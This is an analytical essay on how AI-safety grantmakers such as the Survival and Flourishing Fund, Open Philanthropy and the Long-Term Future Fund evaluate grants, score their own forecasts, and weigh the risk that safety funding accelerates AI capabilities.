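Recommenders draw the curves quickly, even though the curves look precise. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes evaluating well over 100 applications as one of 12 recommenders, with roughly $1 million depending on his decisions. He read most applications once, decided they were unlikely to reach his bar, and moved on. Even applicants he investigated rarely got more than an hour on the phone. Recommenders had three or four meetings of three hours each, or at most about seven minutes of discussion per application. AI models helped him a little in 2024 and could probably help more now.

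Mowshowitz was most confident when somebody he trusted was running or vouching for a project, or when he could verify an impressive achievement. He acknowledged that this favours insiders and didn't think he had fully corrected for it.

Applicants can also benefit from asking for too much because of the shape of the curves. Recommenders used to enter the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount at which more money became useless, and how sharply the curve bent between those points. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 units and the value falls in a straight line to zero at the amount requested. After $50,000, the next dollar is worth 5 units to an applicant who asked for $100,000, but 9 units to one who asked for $500,000. By 2024, recommenders could build a curve from several straight lines, which let them give a high value to the first $100,000 and almost none to the rest. Mowshowitz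 still thought that asking for more usually helped applicants, though less than before.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. An applicant normally has to win a small, fast "speculation grant" before recommenders will consider it. The people who make these grants get more money to give if the recommenders later approve of their choices. This rewards them for finding good projects early, but also for predicting what the recommenders will like.

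### What comparison gains and loses

Ana only compares applicants with each other, so she can leave out the value of the future and the disagreements about it that make estimates per basis point vary so widely. But she has to assume that a larger future would raise the value of both projects in the same proportion. If the fellowship mainly helps people alive today, learning that the future is larger than she thought should change the split.

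Ana also can't tell from her numbers whether either project is better than malaria nets. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million and its own recommenders. An application can enter only one of these rounds, so their recommenders never compare an animal welfare project with a climate project. The budgets largely determine how the money is split between causes before anyone reads an application.

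Agreement between funders is weaker evidence than it appears if they rely on the same people. Suppose three funders each judge projects correctly 80% of the time, and half of all projects are good. The chance that a project is good is about 98% if all three approve it independently, but only 80% if they all repeat one adviser's opinion. Small grants can add to this problem. Mowshowitz wanted to give well-known organisations a little money as an endorsement, which other donors may treat as independent evidence.

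People in the same field can also share a bias without copying each other. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how 50 blog readers with experience in AI alignment valued different things relative to one additional technical researcher trained by a programme like MATS. At the median, one researcher was worth as much as $125,000 for a good grantmaker to distribute, although answers varied widely. Respondents rated a five-percentile improvement in American AI policy about as highly as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker.

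One commenter found this absurdly low for a government that has a budget of $6 trillion and can regulate all the leading AI companies. Respondents with policy experience gave nearly the same answers as those with technical experience, so the result doesn't just reflect technical people favouring their own work. But everyone who answered read the same blog, whose readers may undervalue policy whatever their background. The question was also vague. Another commenter thought about 32 good makers of explanatory videos could improve policy by more than 5%, then found the survey had defined the improvement differently.

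### When one funder displaces another

Ben's $150,000 grant to the lab displaced $60,000 of Ana's money, so the lab ended up with only $90,000 more than it would have had without him. Ana moved her $60,000 to the fellowship, which Ben thinks is worthless, so in effect that part of his grant went there.

Ben would have done better by waiting. If Ana had given first, the lab would have had $100,000, and Ben could have given the other $100,000 it could use and kept $50,000. But if Ana had also waited, the lab would have received nothing. Taking turns within a round largely prevents this, but recommenders also think about funders outside the round. Mowshowitz gave less weight to METR, which evaluates AI models, because he expected it to find money elsewhere. He also gave much less weight to talent programmes, partly because he thought other recommenders would support them. Giving less weight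 to such applicants directs money to those with few alternatives, as long as somebody else does fund the rest.

Matching offers raise the same question. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $2 to the Long-Term Future Fund for every $1 from other donors. A donor's dollar did three dollars' worth of good only if Open Philanthropy's $2 would otherwise have done none. If Open Philanthropy would have made grants half as good as the fund's, the match added one dollar's worth of good and the donor's gift was worth two. If its other grants would have been just as good, the match added nothing. The fund acknowledged this and told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of an option one to three times as good, with the threshold depending on how they valued Open Philanthropy's money.

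The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give. Its algorithm gave applicants who accepted such pledges a boost, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. The boost is reasonable if the outside donors would otherwise have spent the money on themselves, but if they would have given it to a similar charity, the pledge mostly moves money around within the field.

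### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell publishes estimates of what its recommended charities achieve per dollar, and the reasoning behind them. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone had published even rough figures for AI safety charities. Trazzi knew of one yearly comparison of organisations, but it had no concrete measures of impact and had stopped in 2021. Others mentioned models Sempere made that year.

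Michael Dickens, who builds such models, replied that nobody could estimate the effect of a $10 million donation on extinction risk with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but people would have to invent many of the inputs, and readers would disagree about them. He still wanted more people to try, and linked to his own model of a test that measures whether AI systems show concern for animals. Publishing the model exposed an error he might otherwise have missed. Within three hours, Artūrs Kaņepājs pointed out that the test had cost about $30,000, a tenth of what Dickens had assumed.

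Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, said that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. An organisation that works with one political party can become much less useful after an election, and a type of technical research can fall out of favour within a few years. GiveWell can rely on slower evidence, including one study that Zabel believed had taken eight years. She also thought AI safety had fewer small and medium-sized donors who would change their giving in response to public estimates.

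Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund gave more social reasons. AI safety is a small field where people share opinions by word of mouth, and few are both good at evaluating grants and willing to criticise their acquaintances in public. Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to publish their analyses, because they would get money whether or not they did, and publishing could only cause them trouble.

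The difficulty of measuring impact explains why nobody has copied GiveWell's numbers, but not why grantmakers publish so few of their reasons. Chen's explanation for that is more convincing. Longview Philanthropy says private reports let it support confidential and riskier projects, which is a good reason to withhold some details. Longview shares the first report on its Frontier AI Fund with people considering donations of more than $100,000, so smaller donors can't use it to check the fund's judgement.

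Fear of offending grantees is only part of the explanation. When Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy's tiers in 2023, several grantees said they would be happy for theirs to be public. Jonas Vollmer, who had offered to share the Atlas Fellowship's tier, changed his mind because he expected people to misinterpret the tiers. Each tier described a particular grant, but readers could easily have mistaken it for a grade for the whole organisation.

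Even if funders were completely open, people would still disagree about which approaches work. One commenter recommended Longview's Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on the wellbeing of possible conscious AI systems. The commenter thought the distant future was what mattered, and expected broad field-building in digital sentience to attract people to questions about today's AI instead. The fund's manager had the same long-term goal but thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. A cost-effectiveness estimate from either of them would depend mostly on their view of whether this approach works.

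Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested estimating what another million dollars would achieve under a stated set of assumptions. An evaluator could publish one list of charities for donors who expect transformative AI within three years and another for those who expect it after 2040. Rethink Priorities already varies its assumptions in a similar way by modelling different worldviews, but its model treats Longview's AI fund as a single option, so it is little help in choosing between Longview's grantees.

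### What donors use instead

Most small donors either trust a pooled fund or follow someone else's recommendations. Longview's public Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and publishes an annual report on its grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amount it recommends for nearly every successful applicant, but that amount also depends on how much the applicant requested and what other funders were likely to do. Mowshowitz planned a public list of charities after the 2024 round, but decided to leave out any he didn't have enough good things to say about. Readers of such a list can't tell whether he rejected a missing charity or never looked at it.

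Larger donors can pay for advice or join a fund with a narrower focus. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports $10.8 million in contributions to its programme in 2025 and 15 grantees. It explains what individual grants paid for, such as $250,000 towards a new dialogue between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear weapons. It doesn't estimate how much this lowered the risk of war, so a donor can judge whether the strategy is sensible but not whether it is better than funding AI safety.

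Public analysis of individual AI safety projects is still rare. In April 2026, Chen said that Manifund had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of AI safety YouTubers, and planned no others. He added that another initiative, grantmaking.ai, wanted to hire people to do this work on a larger scale. Zabel's point about the small number of donors will be much weaker if staff at AI companies start giving away their new wealth in 2027.

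## Checking past grants and scoring funders' forecasts

A donor who relies on a grantmaker's judgement can test it without observing existential risk. The donor can check whether past grants produced the promised results, or score the predictions that the grantmaker wrote down at the time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

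A forecaster's Brier score is the average penalty across their forecasts, so lower is better. The penalty for each forecast is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Prediction for the first year | Probability | Happened? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group hires two researchers | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
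| It publishes a paper | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Its director leaves | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.18. Perfect foresight would score 0, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If half of all grantees hit their targets, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which ones will succeed. The ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones is called resolution. When about half of the events happen, the two combine as

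Brier score ≈ 0.25 + calibration error − resolution

### Open Philanthropy's predictions

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 2,850 predictions staff had made by March 2022. These predictions covered all of the funder's causes, including cage-free campaigns and vaccine trials, so the results are not specific to existential risk. Staff had scored 743 of the predictions as true or false, and 51% of those were true.

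The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than answering 50% every time. Resolution was only 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. By the formula above, the calibration error was about 0.004, so perfect calibration would have improved the score only to about 0.213. Staff knew roughly how uncertain they were, but were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. One likely reason is that they spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions.

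Prieto found clear overconfidence at the top of the scale, where events that staff considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight such predictions, of which about five came true, but if each had really had a 95% chance, the probability of three or more misses would be under 1%. Commenters on the forum version, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), noticed that most of the other extreme predictions erred in the same direction. Prieto also fitted a line through the ten points of the calibration curve. The 95% confidence interval for its slope was 0.77 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect and anything lower suggests overconfidence. This fit is weaker evidence than it looks because it gives the group of eight predictions as much weight as groups of 40 or more.

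The unscored predictions matter more. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, 602 had not been scored as true or false. Staff had marked 115 as "not assessed" and had not yet dealt with the other 487, mainly because they usually score predictions when a grant comes up for renewal. If those 487 had an average score of 0.30, the whole set would be no better than answering 50% every time. They may well be no worse than the rest, but nobody can tell from the published results.

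The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have chosen easy questions or resolved ambiguous ones generously. Only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes. Predictions also appear in the document that argues for the grant, which gives staff a reason to sound confident. One commenter suggested that somebody else should read the write-up and choose the questions. Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying this, but that outsiders lacked the context to ask good questions and grantmakers had little time to explain it.

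There seems to be no newer public score. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy still referred readers to the 2022 review, although most of the 1,448 predictions not yet due in 2022 had probably come due by then. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports similar results for global health. Of 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had outcomes. Events that staff gave a 17% chance on average happened 25% of the time, likely events happened slightly less often than predicted, and projects tended to run late.

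### Why milestones say little about impact

In a set of slides, Prieto gives the example of predicting an 80% chance that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, would hire at least two postdocs by July 2022. Anyone can check this prediction, but it concerns the first step in the causal chain. A funder that supported ten useless institutes and predicted their hiring perfectly would get an excellent Brier score. A grantee can reach every milestone and still do harm, which is why people still argue about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

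Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal guide to forecasting, defended the practice on more modest grounds. A funder may never learn whether its grant caused a success, but it can learn whether its predictions came true about as often as it said they would. Writing down a number also makes clear whether "likely" means 55% or 90%. A bad score is probably more informative than a good one, because someone who can't predict whether a group will publish anything probably can't predict well whether its publications will reduce risk.

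Brier scores are especially unhelpful for rare successes. Suppose a funder thinks each of its grants has a 2% chance of a huge success, but the true chance is 0.2%. The funder is overvaluing its grants by a factor of ten, but this adds only about 0.0003 to its expected Brier score. It would also need to make about 150 grants without a success before it could reject the 2% estimate at the usual 5% significance level.

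Funders can predict something closer to impact. GiveWell gave a 60% chance that, by April 2023, it would estimate a water-treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. It didn't have enough new data by then to check the forecast, but it can still do so later. Most longtermist grants have no such estimate, and the nearest substitute is an expert's opinion. For example, Open Philanthropy staff predicted a 75% chance that someone they trusted would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. That tests the quality of the work, provided the expert is right.

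### Revisiting the Long-Term Future Fund's grants

Nuño Sempere also tried the simpler method of looking up what grantees had done. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He left out five more, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, aiming to get most of the value of an evaluation in a fraction of the time.

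| Result after about two years | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, but by his own figures, 48% of the grants and 41% of the money went to projects that did at least as well as expected. If the six grantees he had little information about also did well, the share of successful grants would rise to 74%. Those six received more money than any other group. Sempere suspected that they had achieved nothing, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

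Sempere published his reasoning for two grants. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The nine videos he made in the next two years averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 before the grant. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but acknowledged that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which he couldn't measure. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told him that the money had kept it open until it could support itself. Sempere rated it as successful as expected, although he thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier.

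These ratings require judging what the fund should have expected in 2018 or 2019. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If the fund had written down a 20% chance that Miles's average audience would exceed 100,000, an evaluator could see that the result was better than the fund expected. Without such a record, the evaluator has to reconstruct the expectation after seeing the result. Sempere found the reasons for some of the grants opaque, and thought the fund's managers sometimes knew more than they had published.

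A low success rate doesn't prove that the grants were bad. Suppose two projects cost $50,000 each. One has a 10% chance of producing results worth $2 million to the funder, and the other is certain to produce results worth $40,000. The first is worth four times its cost in expectation, but someone who only counts successes will prefer the second, which is worth less than it costs. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. To find out, he would have needed to know how large the successes were. Under his categories, a grant that slightly exceeded expectations counts the same as one that exceeded them a thousandfold.

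In the review, people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. But a fund that requires such experience will favour people who can afford to work unpaid first.

### Why reviewers keep failures private

Sempere shared his full review with some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish it because he expected many grantees to find a public rating unfair or stressful, and because a mistake could do a lot of harm to one person. He later counted two significant errors and about half a dozen minor ones in the review. He published only the totals, so donors could see roughly how often grants had failed without anyone being named, but they couldn't check his classifications.

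Reviewers also get little reward for the work. Larks wrote a yearly comparison of AI safety organisations until 2021. In a reply to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Eevee, 2023), Larks said the comparison had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and that it was never clear how many people it was helping.

Old reviews also lose relevance when the people making the grants change. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the Long-Term Future Fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, which is one reason the new team isn't using its name. Donors to the new Transformative AI Fund can therefore learn little from the 23 grants that Sempere reviewed. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on the new fund with assessments of impact, the first due before the end of 2026. If the managers also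 publish their original predictions, outsiders can compare them with the results.

### Evaluating whole organisations

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, tested whether numerical evaluation would work for organisations as well as single grants. He listed the questions an estimate would have to answer, then used public documents, colleagues' impressions and his own models to answer what he could. He didn't produce estimates he could use to rank the organisations, and he warned readers not to base real decisions on the results.

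Sempere's most quantitative case was the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to produce food if, for example, a nuclear war blocks the sun. A model that ALLFED used gave a 95% chance that an extra dollar for this work was more cost-effective than one for AI safety. With his own inputs, he got 50%. He thought 50% was still a fairly strong case for having an organisation in the area, but his result made him distrust the 95%. He could not establish whether ALLFED was doing the work well. Some colleagues doubted its competence, and it had not answered his questions about its budget and staff.

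He was more positive about a British parliamentary group for future generations, which had built a network of 75 parliamentarians and spent only about $40,000 in 2020. The group said it had not yet changed any government policy, so he was mostly judging whether it was well placed to do so later.

Sempere skimmed the past work of researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He classed about five as working on things he considered valuable, about 14 as "unaligned or unproductive", and four as uncertain. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective", and the numbers do mostly measure how far the centre shared his priorities.

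Sempere also read congressional testimony by researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy, which funded the centre's creation, had worried that drawing attention to AI might lead to premature and harmful regulation. He found the testimony thoughtful and mostly careful, but couldn't tell whether it had affected any policy. He suggested waiting until the end of President Biden's first term and counting how many of the centre's recommendations the government had adopted. That would be a better test of the centre's influence than reading testimony, although the government might have adopted some of the recommendations anyway.

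### Giving What We Can's evaluations of funds

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, began evaluating the funds it recommends in 2023. It originally wanted to know whether a fund reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers said that no fund could meet that standard if taken literally. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) describes the new standard, which is that there should be some plausible worldview on which no other option Giving What We Can has evaluated looks clearly more cost-effective. A fund can meet this standard because it is excellent or because Giving What We Can has evaluated few alternatives.

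Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covers two catastrophic-risk funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Longview fund later called the Emerging Challenges Fund. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and discussion. Giving What We Can recommended both funds and found no good reason to prefer one to the other, so it split the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. It thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process, but should reply to applicants faster and keep better records of why it made its grants.

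Townsend's report on the Longview fund shows how much an outsider could verify. He had partial access to private information about all the fund's grants and to the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. He examined one technical grant in depth and found no serious gap in the argument, but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. He was confident that Longview coordinated well with other funders, though he had not checked detailed examples. He saw only one case in which Longview rejected a grant after seriously considering it, so he couldn't say much about how well it rejected weak projects.

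For an older grant, Townsend checked Longview's forecasts against public information and found that the grantee had done as well as predicted or better. Longview had not checked all of these forecasts itself, and it told him that it now did so only when renewing a grant. As at Open Philanthropy, forecasts about grantees that don't seek renewal may never be scored.

Giving What We Can was not a neutral judge either, because it had started the fund, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports. Townsend disclosed this, and Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications during the evaluation. He also found that the public reports had left out possible downsides that Longview discussed internally, for which he accepted much of the blame.

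Giving What We Can does reject evaluators in other areas. In 2023 it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, because the process did not measure marginal cost-effectiveness well enough. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* reports a similar decision about the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. When staff put the institute's own assumptions into its model of a malaria charity, that charity looked about as good as the ones the institute recommended. Catastrophic-risk funds have no comparable model to test. The 2025 evaluations took about 20 researcher-days each, but both were in global health.

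Both catastrophic-risk funds that passed in 2023 are now closing. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one available and ready, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Giving What We Can aimed to have a result by December. It plans more evaluations in early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund, which should have some grants to examine by then. Until it finishes them, it will hold at least part of the money donated to the Risks and Resilience Fund since October. It lists several other funds as promising but doesn't recommend them yet.

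Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* suggests that donors who want to keep supporting this work consider the Risks and Resilience Fund, which Longview says it has not evaluated in depth. Until recently, half of that fund's money went to Longview, so the two organisations' endorsements of each other are not independent opinions.

### Paying for results afterwards

If good work is easier to recognise than to predict, funders could pay for projects that have already succeeded, which is called retroactive funding. Founders still need money at the start, so the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed impact certificates in 2014. An investor pays for a project and receives a certificate, which a funder can later buy if it likes the results.

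Suppose a project needs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of producing something for which a funder would pay $1 million. The certificate is worth $100,000 on average, twice what an investor would put in. The funder pays nothing for failures, and investors who choose projects well make a profit and can back more projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants use a similar incentive.

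Trials have been small or in other fields. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace bought certificates for a few modest projects in 2015, but no lasting market developed. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten and Manifund tried the idea on forecasting projects with a budget of $20,000, which was too little to show whether investors would choose better than grantmakers. The blockchain project Optimism has run much larger trials, starting in 2021 with a round that shared $1 million among 58 projects, mostly for software and other work that its users could already see. By the third round, fewer than 150 voters had more than 600 applications to judge. Optimism then moved to narrower rounds. In one, voters chose which measures of use to reward instead of judging each project.

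That solution won't work for existential risk, because no measure of use shows how much a project lowered the risk. A buyer in 2030 might know that an AI company had adopted a safety technique, but not whether the technique had prevented a catastrophe. Even finished work is hard to judge. Sempere estimated the impact of ten prize-winning forum posts and later found significant errors in at least three of his evaluations.

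Certificates can also reward dangerous projects. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $1 million worth of good or $2 million worth of harm. On average it does $500,000 worth of harm, but its certificate can't be worth less than zero, so an investor can expect to receive $500,000. A funder could prevent this by promising never to pay more than a project seemed to be worth before it started. But somebody would have to estimate that value in advance, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

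## When AI work might do harm: uncertainty about the sign

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. For example, a safety technique can work as intended and still help an AI company sell a more capable product sooner. If the faster progress adds more danger than the technique removes, the grant that funded it has done harm, even though an evaluator checking milestones would record a success.

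Opinions about whether AI work helps or harms can reverse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, was founded in 2000 to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its staff realised that such a system might wipe out humanity, and in 2005 they began working to reduce that risk. A donor who gave in 2001 to speed up AGI might have hoped by 2006 that the donation had had no effect.

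### Research that also makes AI more capable

The best-known dispute is about training from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method, partly as a step towards alignment, or making AI do what people intend. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, and technology companies then invested far more in AI. Critics conclude that safety researchers supplied an important part of the product that set off a race between AI companies.

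Christiano and other defenders reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, and would soon have used this method anyway, or a cruder one such as training on examples of good answers. They also argue that researchers need models that follow simple instructions before they can study harder alignment problems. The commercial incentive is a good reason to think the method sped up AI development by less than critics fear, but even a small acceleration could outweigh a small gain in safety.

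*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why speed matters. Safety research extends the range of AI systems that people can handle safely, while other research makes the most capable systems more capable. Faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Suppose a grant saves safety researchers three weeks of work but makes every later level of capability arrive one week sooner. When each level arrives, safety research is two weeks ahead of where it would have been without the grant. If capabilities arrive five weeks sooner instead, it is two weeks behind, even though researchers know more on any given date.

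According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), developers are more likely to adopt a safety method with a low "safety tax", meaning one that is easy to add and reduces capabilities very little. The paper's method, which adds synthetic text to a model's training data, appears to reduce general capabilities only slightly. Developers have even more reason to adopt a method that improves their products. A funder that treats adoption by AI companies as a sign of success will therefore tend to reward the methods most likely to speed those companies up.

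Better control over AI can also help people with bad aims. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment methods may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use them. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. *Position* cites suicides that people have linked to badly aligned chatbots, and the greater harm that misaligned systems could do as they act more independently. *Misalignment or misuse?* says that whether a technique is worth using depends on the size of each effect. A technique that lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 50 basis points is worth using if it raises the risk of catastrophic misuse by 10, but not if it raises that risk by 60.

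The same paper recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of possible misuse. Funders could easily require this, although researchers would be judging their own work. The paper also suggests looking for ways to prevent a takeover that don't give anyone fine-grained control over an AI's behaviour.

### Money and staff for AI developers

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the most disputed grant in the field, $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and most of its work advanced the state of the art in AI. Holden Karnofsky joined its board and, with one other director, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work it funded. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived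 within 20 years. OpenAI has since become one of the leading developers, which makes the grant more important whether it did good or harm.

Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI. Campos and Schiff credit Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, with a reply to this criticism in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* In his view, OpenAI was virtually certain to have started without the grant. He thought it would most likely have raised its next funding round and created its for-profit company somewhat before 2019, and that its other early funders might have given more.

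One commenter objected that research at the frontier is partly luck. In the commenter's example, each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. If OpenAI could have afforded no other experiments, $30 million would have given it a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If it could already afford 300, 30 more experiments would have raised its chance only from 95.1% to 96.4%. The person defending the grant pointed out that OpenAI's founders had pledged up to $1 billion, and that investors in another AI laboratory had kept funding it because of a good story and much smaller milestones.

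Moskovitz's reply is convincing about OpenAI's survival, and it also suggests that the grant may have delayed the company's turn to commercial investors. But if the money made little difference, the case for the grant depends almost entirely on the influence of the board seat, which is very hard to measure. A commenter in the same discussion credits Karnofsky with encouraging the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, but adds that it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes.

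Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew the grant by asking whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping. These were sensible questions, but nine years later people still disagree about the answers to both. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties matter more when no later result can correct a biased judgement, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

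People in the safety field have helped AI developers in other ways. Campos and Schiff write that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Training programmes also supply developers with staff. Asya Bergal's defence of field-building describes the careers of several people, including one who led Harvard's AI safety group and later joined OpenAI.

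Suppose a programme adds 20 people to the AI workforce. Sixteen do safety research, and four help companies make AI more capable. The programme does harm overall only if, on average, each of the four does more than four times as much harm as each of the 16 does good. If the companies would otherwise have hired equally capable people, the four do almost no extra harm. Similarly, the 16 do less extra good if they take jobs that other capable safety researchers would have filled.

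Safety-minded employees might also change a company's decisions from inside, though how likely this is depends partly on the company. According to Campos and Schiff, some people in the field think OpenAI and Anthropic take the risks much more seriously than developers such as Meta, while others think these two companies have done the most to accelerate AI. Funders who agree on how many graduates each company would hire could therefore still disagree about whether a grant does more good than harm.

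### Backlash and harmful field-building

A clumsy campaign can turn a technical issue into a partisan one or make officials less willing to listen to the next group. Rethink Priorities notes in its methodology that one bad action can harm related projects. It thinks this risk is probably most serious for AI funders, because many groups try to influence policy in the same places.

Suppose ten groups each have a 30% chance of getting a useful law passed. A new group has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that halves the others' chances. On average, this risk reduces the number of useful laws the others get passed by 0.075 (0.05 × 10 × 0.15). If the new group also has a 30% chance of getting a useful law passed, it is well worth funding. If its chance is only 5%, it does more harm than good on average, even though it will probably never cause a scandal.

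Campaigners can reply that staying quiet is risky too, because companies will still lobby and governments will still make laws. That is a reason to compare a campaign with what would happen without it, but it is a weaker defence of a campaign whose main effect is to make better campaigners less welcome.

Even careful warnings about AI could do harm, because AI models learn from published text. *Alignment Pretraining* states in its subtitle that discussion of AI causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". If that is right, writing about dangerous AI could make models slightly more likely to behave dangerously. Developers can respond by adding other text to the training data, as the paper proposes, so this does not seem to be a strong reason to stop publishing.

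In an appendix to her 2026 defence of field-building, Bergal writes that such work can misrepresent important ideas to a wide audience, alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or empower people who make the field worse. Her example of serious harm is Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder convicted of fraud. Her best guess is that groups working on global catastrophic risks have still done much more good than harm. She expects most programmes run by thoughtful, well-informed people to be very positive, and encourages sceptics to look for particular ones they could support.

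Looking at programmes separately is good advice, since a workshop for graduate students and a mass advertising campaign can fail in different ways. But Bergal gives the overall verdict as an intuition and says she leaves out most of the arguments against it. Her team's surveys can't settle whether the verdict is right, because they miss the people a programme put off and because one person's later actions may outweigh everyone else's.

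### The arithmetic of backfire

Evaluators can put these possibilities into a formula. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, separates the chance that a project changes the risk at all from the chance that the change is good or bad:

expected effect = chance of any effect × (chance good × benefit − chance bad × harm)

The chances of good and bad apply only if the project has an effect, so they add up to 100%.

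By default, Rethink Priorities' 2023 model gives a large AI safety project, costing at least $8 billion, a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. A bad effect is 30% as large as a good one, so if success would lower the risk of extinction by 100 basis points, a backfire would raise it by 30.

| Assumption about harm | Calculation | Expected effect, as a share of the benefit |
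|---|---|---|
| 30% as large as the benefit (default) | 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) | +1.65% |
| As large as the benefit | 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3) | +1.08% |
| 30% as large, counted five times | 0.027 × (0.7 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.3) | +0.68% |
| As large as the benefit, counted five times | 0.027 × (0.7 − 5 × 0.3) | −2.16% |

A funder who gives harms five times their usual weight, as the downside-critical profile does, would therefore still approve the default project. The result becomes negative only when the harm is also larger than the default.

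At the break-even point, the good and bad parts are equal, so

harm ÷ benefit = chance good ÷ chance bad

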